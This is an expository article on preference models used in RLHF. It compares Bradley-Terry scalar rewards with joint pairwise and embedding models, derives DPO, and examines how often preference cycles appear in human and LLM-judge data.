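# Preference models that judge two responses together

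## Preference probabilities and three ways to model them

A preference model is a neural network that predicts which of two responses to a prompt people would choose. Developers use preference models to pick the best of several candidate responses and to train language models to give responses that people like. The second use is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference models learn from comparisons because people often find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to score a single text, and their comparisons are more reliable, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

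The usual preference model scores each response separately and then compares the scores. A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and both responses together and returns the probability that the first response is better. Both kinds learn from the same data and use the same few definitions.

### From one choice to a probability

A person reads two responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Response $a$ explains in two sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. Response $b$ explains the same thing over a page, with a note on sunsets. The person picks $a$.

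A second reader may well pick $b$. The trained labellers OpenAI hired to compare responses for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes as quite high. One choice is therefore weak evidence about a pair, so it is natural to model the probability of each choice.

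The preference function, $P(a \succ b \mid x)$, is the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ for prompt $x$. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $a$. If every comparison has a winner, $P(a \succ b \mid x)$ and $P(b \succ a \mid x)$ sum to one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) equates it with the choice probability in statistical models of paired comparison that go back to 1927.

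Probabilities are awkward to add and subtract, so much of the mathematics uses the log-odds instead. This is the preference score:

$$s(a, b \mid x) = \log \frac{P(a \succ b \mid x)}{1 - P(a \succ b \mid x)}$$

The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns a score back into a probability. A score of 0 gives 0.5, which is a tie, a score of 1 gives 0.73, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the score.

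### The Bradley-Terry model

So far, the preference function is unrestricted. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, and each pair could have any probability. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, makes the strong assumption that each response has a reward $r(x, y)$ and that the preference score of any pair is the difference between the two rewards.

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}}$$

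If the short answer about the sky has a reward of 2 and the long one has a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that the short answer is chosen 73% of the time.

Now add a third response $c$ with a reward of 0. The score between $b$ and $c$ is then 1 in $b$'s favour, and the score between $a$ and $c$ is 2 in $a$'s favour, so the model predicts that $a$ is preferred to $c$ with probability 0.88. Nobody has to compare $a$ with $c$ to get this probability. For ten responses, ten rewards determine the probabilities for all 45 pairs. But if labellers split evenly between $a$ and $c$, no three rewards can reproduce that along with the other two probabilities. The model also cannot represent cycles, in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$.

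The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as rewards of 2 and 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the reward "scale-free" for this reason, which is a little imprecise, because doubling the rewards from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

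### What the networks compute

A transformer, the kind of network used in nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each vector with information from the vectors of other tokens.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, uses two kinds of attention. Attention in the encoder is bidirectional, which means every position can draw on every other position in the input. The decoder uses causal attention, in which a mask blocks later positions so that each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. Language models that generate text use causal attention because the later words do not exist yet.

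The difference matters when two responses share one input. If a causal network reads $a$ and then $b$, the vectors for $b$ can include information about $a$, but the vectors for $a$ contain nothing about $b$. In a bidirectional encoder, the vectors for each response can include information about the other, but one response still comes first. Attention alone does not account for order, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains, so transformers add a code for each token's position to its vector.

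An output head is a small final layer that turns one or more of these vectors into the output a task requires, such as a probability for every possible next token in text generation or a single number for a reward. In a causal network, the head usually reads the vector of the last token, because only that position has access to the whole text. Developers rarely train such a network from scratch. They usually take a language model already trained on a large body of text, replace its head, and fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on a smaller dataset for the new task.

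### Three designs and their costs

A scalar reward model reads the prompt and one response and returns one number. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took a fine-tuned language model, removed the layer that predicts words and trained it to output a scalar. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes essentially the same construction as standard, with a single linear layer on the last token's vector. Ranking $K$ responses takes $K$ passes through the network and a sort.

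A joint pairwise model reads the prompt and both responses in one input and outputs a preference between the responses. Attention can then link a claim in one response with the corresponding claim in the other before the network reduces either response to a number. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built PairRanker, the ranker in *LLM-BLENDER*, this way, arguing that responses from good language models differ only subtly and that even people struggle to grade one without seeing the other. The drawback is the number of pairs to compare. Their test set had 11 candidate responses per prompt, which makes 55 pairs, or 110 passes when the network reads each pair in both orders.

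An embedding model processes each response separately, as a scalar reward model does, but returns a vector, the preference embedding. A fixed rule then computes a preference score from any two vectors. The main example is the General Preference Model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Embedding $K$ responses again takes $K$ runs of the network. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the complexity as $O(2dK)$ for vectors of length $2d$, against $O(K^2)$ for joint models. The $O(2dK)$ figure excludes the comparisons themselves. Scoring every pair still takes $K(K-1)/2$ applications of the rule, but each is a short calculation that takes almost no compute next to a pass through a network with billions of parameters.

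| Design | One pass reads | One pass returns | Passes for $K$ responses | Passes for 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | prompt, one response | a number | $K$ | 10 |
| Joint pairwise model | prompt, two responses | a verdict on the pair | $K(K-1)/2$, or $K(K-1)$ in both orders | 45 or 90 |
| Embedding model | prompt, one response | a vector | $K$, plus cheap arithmetic per pair | 10 |

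The same trade-off arose earlier in a related problem, finding sentences with similar meanings. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences with a network that processes two at a time would take about 50 million passes, or 65 hours on then-current hardware. Computing one vector per sentence took about 5 seconds, and comparing the vectors took about 0.01 seconds.

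On arguments about topics absent from the training data, Reimers and Gurevych found that the faster design, with separate vectors, had a correlation with human ratings about seven points lower than the joint network's. On familiar topics the gap was under one point. They attribute the difference to word-by-word comparison, which only the joint network can do. This result is only suggestive for preference models, because similarity is easier than preference to represent with vectors. Similarity is symmetric, so $a$ is as close to $b$ as $b$ is to $a$. A preference rule has to change sign when the responses trade places, and the usual measures of similarity between vectors do not.

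### Training on pairs and judging in pairs

The word "pairwise" causes a good deal of confusion, because scalar reward models learn from pairs too. Their loss for a comparison in which response $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

which is logistic regression on the difference between two rewards. With rewards of 2 and 1 for the answers about the sky, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the short one and 1.31 if the labeller chose the long one. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss small.

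The network, however, processes each response separately, and the two scores are compared only by subtraction. This reduced the computation needed to train InstructGPT's reward model. Labellers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, and a ranking of 9 contains 36 comparisons, but the model needed only 9 passes to train on all of them. After training, the subtraction is dropped, and the model takes one prompt and one response and returns a number. Jiang and colleagues criticise earlier rankers, including InstructGPT's reward model, for scoring each response alone. A contrastive loss does not train a network to compare responses directly.

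A preference model is pairwise if its score for $a$ against $b$ need not be the difference between two numbers, one assigned to each response. A joint model is pairwise, and so is an embedding model whose comparison rule allows more than subtraction, even though it reads the responses one at a time.

Munos and colleagues also point out that the scalar reward that best fits the data can change when the mix of responses changes, because it implicitly compares each response with the others in the training set. For a model that takes both responses as input, the correct prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which other pairs are in the data. This difference disappears if people's choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly, because a single set of rewards then fits every pair. How far real preferences depart from Bradley-Terry is an empirical question.

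Most preference tuning of language models still uses scalar Bradley-Terry reward models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### How preferences train a language model

For the purposes of training, a language model is a policy: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Standard RLHF first fits a scalar reward model and then adjusts the policy to maximise

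$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short, is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the policy matches a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and grows as the two drift apart. The constant $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and without a brake the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

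Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that their paper introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It starts from a known result about the policy that maximises the expression above:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

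$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

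$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The policy now also serves as a reward model, with $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as its implicit reward. The loss has no KL term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that it still includes the KL penalty implicitly through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

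At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy must raise the odds of the winner over the loser by a factor of $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000, for the implicit rewards to predict the winner with probability 0.73. Raising the probability of every token in a 200-token response by about 5% is enough to do this. Each training step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit rewards order wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

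DPO requires only a label for which response won, so the labels can come from a person or from any of the three kinds of preference model. In every case, the loss fits an implicit scalar reward under the Bradley-Terry model, even when the labels come from a pairwise model, which may capture preferences that no scalar reward can express. Training methods that use the preference probabilities directly avoid this step.

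## What a scalar reward cannot represent

Bradley-Terry rewards cannot represent cyclic preferences. Less obviously, they also cannot represent some preferences that have a consistent order from best to worst.

### Transitivity and additivity

Preferences are transitive if $a$ beats $c$ whenever $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$. When preferences are probabilities, transitivity has stricter and looser versions. Each version applies to three responses to one prompt where $P(a \succ b)$ and $P(b \succ c)$ are both at least one half.

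- Weak stochastic transitivity requires $P(a \succ c) \ge \tfrac12$.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires $P(a \succ c)$ to be at least as large as the larger of $P(a \succ b)$ and $P(b \succ c)$.
- Additivity requires the preference scores to add up: $s(a,c) = s(a,b) + s(b,c)$.

For a fixed prompt, Bradley-Terry and additivity are the same assumption. Bradley-Terry implies additivity because $r(a) - r(c)$ is the sum of $r(a) - r(b)$ and $r(b) - r(c)$. Conversely, if the scores add up for every three responses, we can choose any response $z$ and define $r(y) = s(y,z)$. The difference between two of these rewards is then the preference score of the pair.

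In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov use an example to show how much the three conditions differ. They start with additive scores of 1 for $a$ over $b$, 1 for $b$ over $c$ and 2 for $a$ over $c$. They then add $t$ to each score of 1 and subtract $t$ from the score of 2.

| $t$ | $P(a \succ b)$ and $P(b \succ c)$ | $P(a \succ c)$ | Strictest condition that holds |
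|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 | additivity |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.85 | strong transitivity |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | weak transitivity |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.27 | none, because $c$ beats $a$ |

Additivity fails as soon as $t$ is above zero, but $a$ still beats $c$ until $t$ reaches 2.

### Preferences with an order that Bradley-Terry cannot fit

Suppose people choose $a$ over $b$ 75% of the time and $b$ over $c$ 75% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. In Bradley-Terry, reward differences add and odds therefore multiply, so the odds of choosing $a$ over $c$ must be 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If people actually choose $a$ over $c$ 75% of the time, their preferences satisfy strong transitivity, but no three rewards can reproduce them.

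Training then has to compromise. If the data contain every pair equally often, the loss is lowest when each response $y$ satisfies

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $y$ against the other responses, and the right side is the actual number. The fitted model therefore matches every response's average win rate, even when its predictions for individual pairs are wrong. In the example, it predicts 0.68 for $a$ over $b$, 0.68 for $b$ over $c$ and 0.82 for $a$ over $c$. Each prediction is off by 0.07, but the model ranks the three responses correctly.

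Scalar rewards can also rank responses in the wrong order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards rank responses by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any reward. Under this ranking, a response that narrowly beats every rival can place below one that narrowly loses to it but beats the others by wide margins.

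*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which Elo can rank a player above one that usually beats it. Elo, the rating system used in chess, has the same formula as Bradley-Terry. In one game, $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ with probability 0.55, and $b$ beats $c$ with probability 0.90. The average win rate is 0.55 for $a$ and 0.675 for $b$, so the fitted model ranks $b$ first and gives $a$ only a 0.41 chance of beating $b$. Strong transitivity would rule this out when every pair is equally common, because the better of two players would do at least as well against every third player.

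None of this requires giving up on a ranking. Bertrand and colleagues suggest two numbers for each player, a strength $u$ and a positive consistency $v$, with

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)\big)$$

The stronger player is always the favourite, so there are no cycles, but the scores need not be additive. In the example that Bradley-Terry could not fit, strengths of 0.55, 0 and −0.55 with consistencies of 1, 2 and 1 give the stronger player a 0.75 chance of winning in all three pairs. Non-additive scores are therefore a reason to doubt Bradley-Terry, but not evidence of cycles. On games between strong players on the chess site Lichess, Bertrand and colleagues recovered a fully transitive pattern once they kept only pairs of players with more than 80 games.

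### Three responses in a cycle

Suppose $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each with probability 0.75. A scalar reward $r$ cannot agree with all three preferences, because that would require $r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a)$. It can agree with two by ranking the responses in the order $abc$, $bca$ or $cab$, so the highest accuracy it can reach on a three-cycle is two thirds.

Maximum-likelihood training does not optimize for that limit. Each response wins 75% of its comparisons with one rival and 25% with the other, so all three have an average win rate of one half. Equal rewards match those averages, so the fitted model predicts 0.5 for every pair.

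It may seem odd that training prefers this to an order that gets two pairs right. The reason is that the three reward differences around the cycle always sum to zero:

$$\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) + \big(r(b)-r(c)\big) + \big(r(c)-r(a)\big) = 0$$

Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 rank two of the pairs correctly, each by a margin of 1, and the third incorrectly by a margin of 2. Compared with equal rewards, the one large error raises the logistic loss more than the two correct rankings lower it, so the average loss is 0.92 instead of 0.69.

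Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model and their embedding model on four small datasets of cyclic preferences. The embedding model scored 100% on all four. The Bradley-Terry model scored 50.0% on one and between 61.6% and 62.9% on the others. Zhang and colleagues compare its performance to random guessing, which is fair for the 50.0% score. But if the test pairs cover whole three-cycles, the other scores are closer to the two-thirds limit than to chance.

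### How cycles arise

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each of its members has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet made this observation about voting in 1785. Three annotators with the following rankings are enough:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| Annotator 2 | $b$ | $c$ | $a$ |
| Annotator 3 | $c$ | $a$ | $b$ |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer $a$ to $b$, annotators 1 and 2 prefer $b$ to $c$, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer $c$ to $a$. Their preference function therefore has a cycle in which every probability is two thirds, even though no annotator made a mistake or changed their mind.

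Most cycles will be less symmetric, and Bradley-Terry does choose an order for those. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example with 100 delegates and four budget proposals. Among the first three, 70 delegates prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C and 55 prefer C to A. The average win rates are 57.5% for A, 50% for C and 42.5% for B, so Bradley-Terry ranks them A, C, B. That order agrees with the 70–30 majority but contradicts both 55–45 majorities, because the one large margin outweighs the two small ones in the fit.

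One person's preferences can also form a cycle if the deciding criterion depends on the pair. For example, a judge might pick the more accurate response when the accuracy scores differ by at least 2 points, and the clearer one otherwise.

| | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 7 | 9 |
| $b$ | 8 | 8 |
| $c$ | 9 | 7 |

The judge picks $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$ for clarity, because accuracy differs by only 1 point in each pair. But $c$ is 2 points more accurate than $a$, so the judge picks $c$ over $a$. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the same general explanation for cycles, which is that items have several features and different features decide different comparisons.

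Zhang and colleagues built their cyclic datasets on this principle from UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for responses where one criterion favours $a$ over $b$, another favours $b$ over $c$, and so on until the last response is favoured over $a$, and labelled each pair using the criterion that fit the cycle. These datasets test whether a model can learn a cycle, but they are not evidence that people's overall preferences are cyclic. If the prompt had named the criterion for each comparison, even a scalar reward could have fitted the labels, because it can give the same response a different reward under each prompt.

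### The argument for a general preference function

Zhang and colleagues, like Munos and colleagues before them, argue that preference models should not be limited to scalar rewards. Written out in steps, the case goes roughly like this:

1. A preference model should predict the preferences of the people who supply the labels.
2. Those preferences can contain cycles.
3. A scalar reward cannot represent a cycle.
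4. So a scalar reward cannot represent all human preferences.
5. A model that cannot represent some preferences is worse in use than one that can.
6. So developers should use a model that can represent any preference function.

Steps 2 and 3 are true, and step 4 follows from them. But step 2 shows only that cycles are possible, and we would have to measure how often they occur.

Zhang and colleagues also offer two cases from UltraFeedback as cycles that arise without any change of criterion. In one, three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi. They say that "some evaluators" would prefer B to C while "others" would prefer C to A, but give no count of either group. The four published ratings add up to 17 for C, 14 for A and 13 for B, which is an ordinary ranking. The case plausibly describes how a group might disagree, but it is not an observed cycle.

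Someone could also reject step 1 by arguing that cyclic preferences are mistakes, which a good model should smooth away. The traditional support for this view is the money pump. A person who prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$ starts with $c$, pays a little to swap it for $b$, pays again for $a$, and pays once more to get $c$ back. The economist Peter Fishburn replied that measuring the person's loss in money assumes transitivity. Brandl and Brandt add that a person offered all three options at once, including random mixtures of them, could take the best mixture and refuse every later trade.

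Fishburn had by then worked out a theory of utility for such preferences. Ordinary utility gives each option a number $u$. His skew-symmetric bilinear utility, published in 1982, gives each pair a number $\phi(a,b)$, where $\phi(a,b) = -\phi(b,a)$ and a positive value means that $a$ is preferred. For two random mixtures of options, $\phi$ is the average over the pairs they might produce. Ordinary utility is the special case $\phi(a,b) = u(a) - u(b)$, which has the same form as Bradley-Terry.

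The theory also offers a way to choose when every option loses to another. It is called a maximal lottery, a random mixture of the options that no other mixture beats on average. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and, independently, to Fishburn in 1984. For the budget proposals, the maximal lottery gives C a probability of two thirds and A and B one sixth each. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same votes ranks A first.

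This literature contains good arguments that cyclic preferences can be coherent, but they do not show whether a particular cycle in annotation data reflects real disagreement or careless labelling.

### Does the limitation matter in use?

Step 5 is the weakest part of the argument. A model can be unable to represent something and lose very little by it.

Duan and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up tournament of 96 games between eight pairs of players. A transitive model picks the wrong favourite in two of the eight pairs, but it still predicts 64.6% of games correctly, against 66.7% for a model that picks every favourite correctly. The gap is small because those two pairs account for only six games, and upsets limit both models in the rest. Duan and colleagues conclude that average accuracy can hide errors that matter a great deal when a decision depends on one of the affected pairs.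 It is also reasonable to conclude from the small gap that the errors matter little. Which reading applies depends on what the model is for.

Many preference datasets cannot contain cycles, because a cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt and these datasets have only two. If each prompt comes with one preferred and one rejected response, some set of scalar rewards orders every pair correctly. RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, uses pairs of this kind, so cycles in the test cannot explain the gains that Zhang and colleagues report on it.

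Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train language models, which is a more direct test of step 5. They compared the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges responses against those of a reference model. With GPT-4-turbo as both judge and reference, the embedding model led to a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons. But it also led to longer responses, which language-model judges tend to favour. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, the embedding model was ahead in 2 comparisons and behind in 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model may score thorough answers higher. That is possible, but the experiment does not show that representing more preferences produces a better language model.

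### When an average is the right summary

A more basic reply to step 5 is that a developer may only want to know which responses people generally like, not the whole preference function. The average win rate is a sensible measure of that, and Bradley-Terry recovers its order. On the symmetric cycle, equal rewards are then correct, because no response does better on average than any other. Halpern and colleagues note that this kind of average favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. That may well be desirable for a general-purpose assistant, though critics of the Borda rule complain that it rewards blandness.

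Munos and colleagues object that an average win rate changes with the mix of responses. If a near-copy of $b$ is added to the cycle with probabilities of 0.75, response $a$ has two rivals that it usually beats, and its average win rate rises from 0.50 to 0.58. Response $c$ has two that it usually loses to, and its average falls to 0.42. The three responses were tied, but Bradley-Terry now ranks them $a$, $b$, $c$, although nobody's preferences have changed. Language models often paraphrase the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near neighbours, but the developer must decide what counts as near.

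Average win rate also differs from average benefit. Suppose each annotator gets some benefit between 0 and 1 from each response, and chooses between responses with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on those benefits. Comparisons contain little information about how much people care, so any method that relies on them can miss the response with the greatest average benefit. Halpern and colleagues report worst-case bounds on the resulting loss, measured as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit achieved. When annotators choose almost deterministically, the worst-case ratio for Bradley-Terry without a KL penalty is at least about twice that of a maximal lottery, which has the best possible guarantee given the same comparisons. The gap on ordinary data could be much smaller, but these bounds count against the assumption that a scalar reward is the safe choice whenever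 the goal is to please people on average.

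## How often preferences are cyclic

When three responses are compared in pairs, with one verdict per pair, the verdicts sometimes form a cycle by chance. If the responses are equally good, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles, so the chance rate is 25%. Bradley-Terry rewards of 1, 0 and −1 still produce a cycle about 13% of the time, although the underlying preferences have no cycle. Counting cyclic verdicts can therefore greatly overstate how often the underlying preferences are cyclic.

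### People choosing between gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky had people choose repeatedly between pairs of gambles. Neighbouring gambles had nearly the same chance of winning but different prizes, so a person might choose by the prize, but for gambles further apart, the difference in the chance of winning was hard to ignore. This is the same kind of rule that led the judge of accuracy and clarity into a cycle, and some of Tversky's participants also chose in cycles.

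Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober questioned this interpretation in papers from 2010 and 2011. They argued that a person can have a consistent ranking on every occasion and still change rankings between occasions. Whenever such a person ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, they also rank $a$ above $c$, which gives

$$P(a \succ c) \ge P(a \succ b) + P(b \succ c) - 1$$

If someone always has a consistent ranking, the three probabilities around a cycle can sum to at most 2. A cycle with probabilities of two thirds each just meets this limit, so it could come from such a person, but a cycle with probabilities of 0.75 each could not. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that the results of many of them are consistent with transitive preferences. Singh and Davidov acknowledge the debate but still regard intransitivity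 as a recurring empirical finding.

The reanalysis has limited relevance to preference models, because Regenwetter and colleagues asked whether a person is ever inconsistent, whereas a preference model has to predict choice probabilities. Someone who switches between the three rankings in Condorcet's example has a cyclic preference function, even if they are consistent at any given moment. The limit of 2 is still useful for diagnosis. If the probabilities around a cycle clearly sum to more than 2, disagreement between people with consistent rankings cannot fully explain them.

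Tversky also designed his gambles to produce cycles. His results show that people can have cyclic preferences, but they provide very little evidence about how often this happens when people compare chatbot answers.

### Language models as judges

Most recent measurements are of language-model judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better of two responses. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used GPT-4-Turbo to compare responses to the AlpacaEval prompts. They showed the judge each pair in both orders, calculated a preference probability from each output and averaged the two. Across four sets of three models, the share of prompts that produced a cycle ranged from 0.25% to 2.86%, and it was highest for the set whose models were closest in overall quality.

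The paper's main figures are higher, at 3.98% to 8.45%, because it counts averages between 0.475 and 0.525 as ties and includes violations that involve ties. One such violation is a triple in which $a$ ties with $b$ and $b$ ties with $c$, but $a$ beats $c$. These preferences can still be consistent. For example, Bradley-Terry rewards of 0.16, 0.08 and 0 give probabilities of 0.52, 0.52 and 0.54, which this method would count as two ties and a win. *TrustJudge* (2025) also includes such triples in its measure of non-transitivity. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) reports that ties account for 85–90% of the violations that *TrustJudge* documents.

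Averaging over both orders removes some of the violations. For GPT-4-Turbo, Xu and colleagues found 17% to 44% fewer violations, including those involving ties, than when they showed each pair in one random order. Most of the remaining strict cycles involved a verdict that depended on order. In the set of closely matched models, 23 prompts produced a cycle after averaging, and in 22 of them at least one verdict changed when the responses were swapped. Of the 217 prompts on which all three verdicts were the same in both orders, only one produced a cycle.

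A poor judge can still produce few cycles. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the order of the responses affected at least one verdict on more than 96% of prompts, yet after averaging, strict cycles occurred on at most 1.99%. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, then determine the result. A judge that always picks the longer response will never produce a cycle. Conversely, asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering made its verdicts less sensitive to order but raised the number of cyclic prompts from 23 to 47.

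Brocai and Becker tested six newer but fairly small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 school reading texts and 200 student essays, and found no strict cycles. Their method makes cycles hard to find because it counts a verdict that changes with the order as a tie, so a cycle needs three verdicts that each stay the same in both orders. The result is consistent with the single cycle among 217 prompts for GPT-4-Turbo, but Brocai and Becker caution that it may not carry over from school texts to other uses of language-model judges.

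Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models judge eight summaries of each of 30 articles. They had each pair judged three times, but do not mention averaging over both orders. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge and the criterion. Gupta and Kumar emphasise the more alarming figure that 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle. But eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a rate of 0.8% would put at least one cycle in about 36% of articles if cycles occurred independently.

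Their results show that cycles were much more common for some articles than others. When Mistral-Small judged coherence, 4.1% of triples were cyclic. If the cycles had occurred independently, about 90% of articles would have had at least one, but only 50% did. On the worst article, 30.4% of triples were cyclic, which is above the chance rate.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports higher violation rates for judges of long answers to questions, at 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Part of the difference may come from which triples are counted. If $b$ beats both $a$ and $c$, the verdict between $a$ and $c$ cannot create a cycle, and the paper classes such a triple as not testable. A transitive triple is testable only when the response shared by the first two comparisons ranks in the middle, which happens a third of the time. Leaving out untestable triples therefore removes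 most transitive triples but no cycles, which raises the violation rate. If the published rates leave out all such triples, they correspond to roughly 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model called JEV compared every pair among 80 responses. Of the 82,160 triples, 639 (0.8%) were cyclic. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 98.4% of the triples tested for it, but strong stochastic transitivity held in only 80.2%. For this judge, preferences that have an order but do not fit Bradley-Terry were much more common than cycles. Some violations of strong stochastic transitivity may be tiny, because two probabilities close to one leave little room for the third to be larger.

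In all these studies, strict cycles are well below the chance rate of 25%. They occur mostly among responses of similar quality, where a scalar reward loses little. The studies measure judges' preferences, which matter for training when a judge supplies the labels, but people's preferences could be more or less cyclic.

### Majority votes and the Luce model

A theorem by Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, appears to settle the matter for groups of people. They prove that majority preferences contain a cycle with a probability that approaches one as the number of responses grows. The theorem has the following assumptions:

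- At least three labellers each give a strict ranking of all $n$ responses to a prompt.
- The labellers draw their rankings independently from the same Luce model. Each response $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$, and a labeller picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then the second from those that remain, and so on.
- All the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds.

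The probability of a cycle is then at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$, where the constants depend on the number of labellers and the bounds. The chance of avoiding a cycle falls exponentially because we can divide the responses into separate groups of three, and each group can form a cycle independently of the others.

But the Luce model has a property that changes what the theorem means. A labeller ranks $i$ above $j$ if they pick $i$ first, which happens with probability

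$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

This is Bradley-Terry with a reward of $\log \lambda_i$. The preference function for the whole population therefore has no cycles, and a scalar reward represents it exactly. The cycles in the theorem come from taking majority votes among a limited number of labellers. If the set of responses is fixed and their weights all differ, these cycles disappear as the number of labellers grows.

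If three labellers rank responses at random, their majority votes on any three responses form a cycle one time in 18. Nine responses contain 84 triples, so on average between four and five would be cyclic, even though the population has no preference between any two responses.

If only these three people's preferences count, as on a committee, their cycles are real and a scalar reward cannot represent them. Developers normally treat labellers as a sample from a larger group, in which case the theorem describes sampling noise. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem to explain why scalar rewards are inadequate. The theorem is weak support for that claim, because under its own assumptions a scalar reward correctly models the population.

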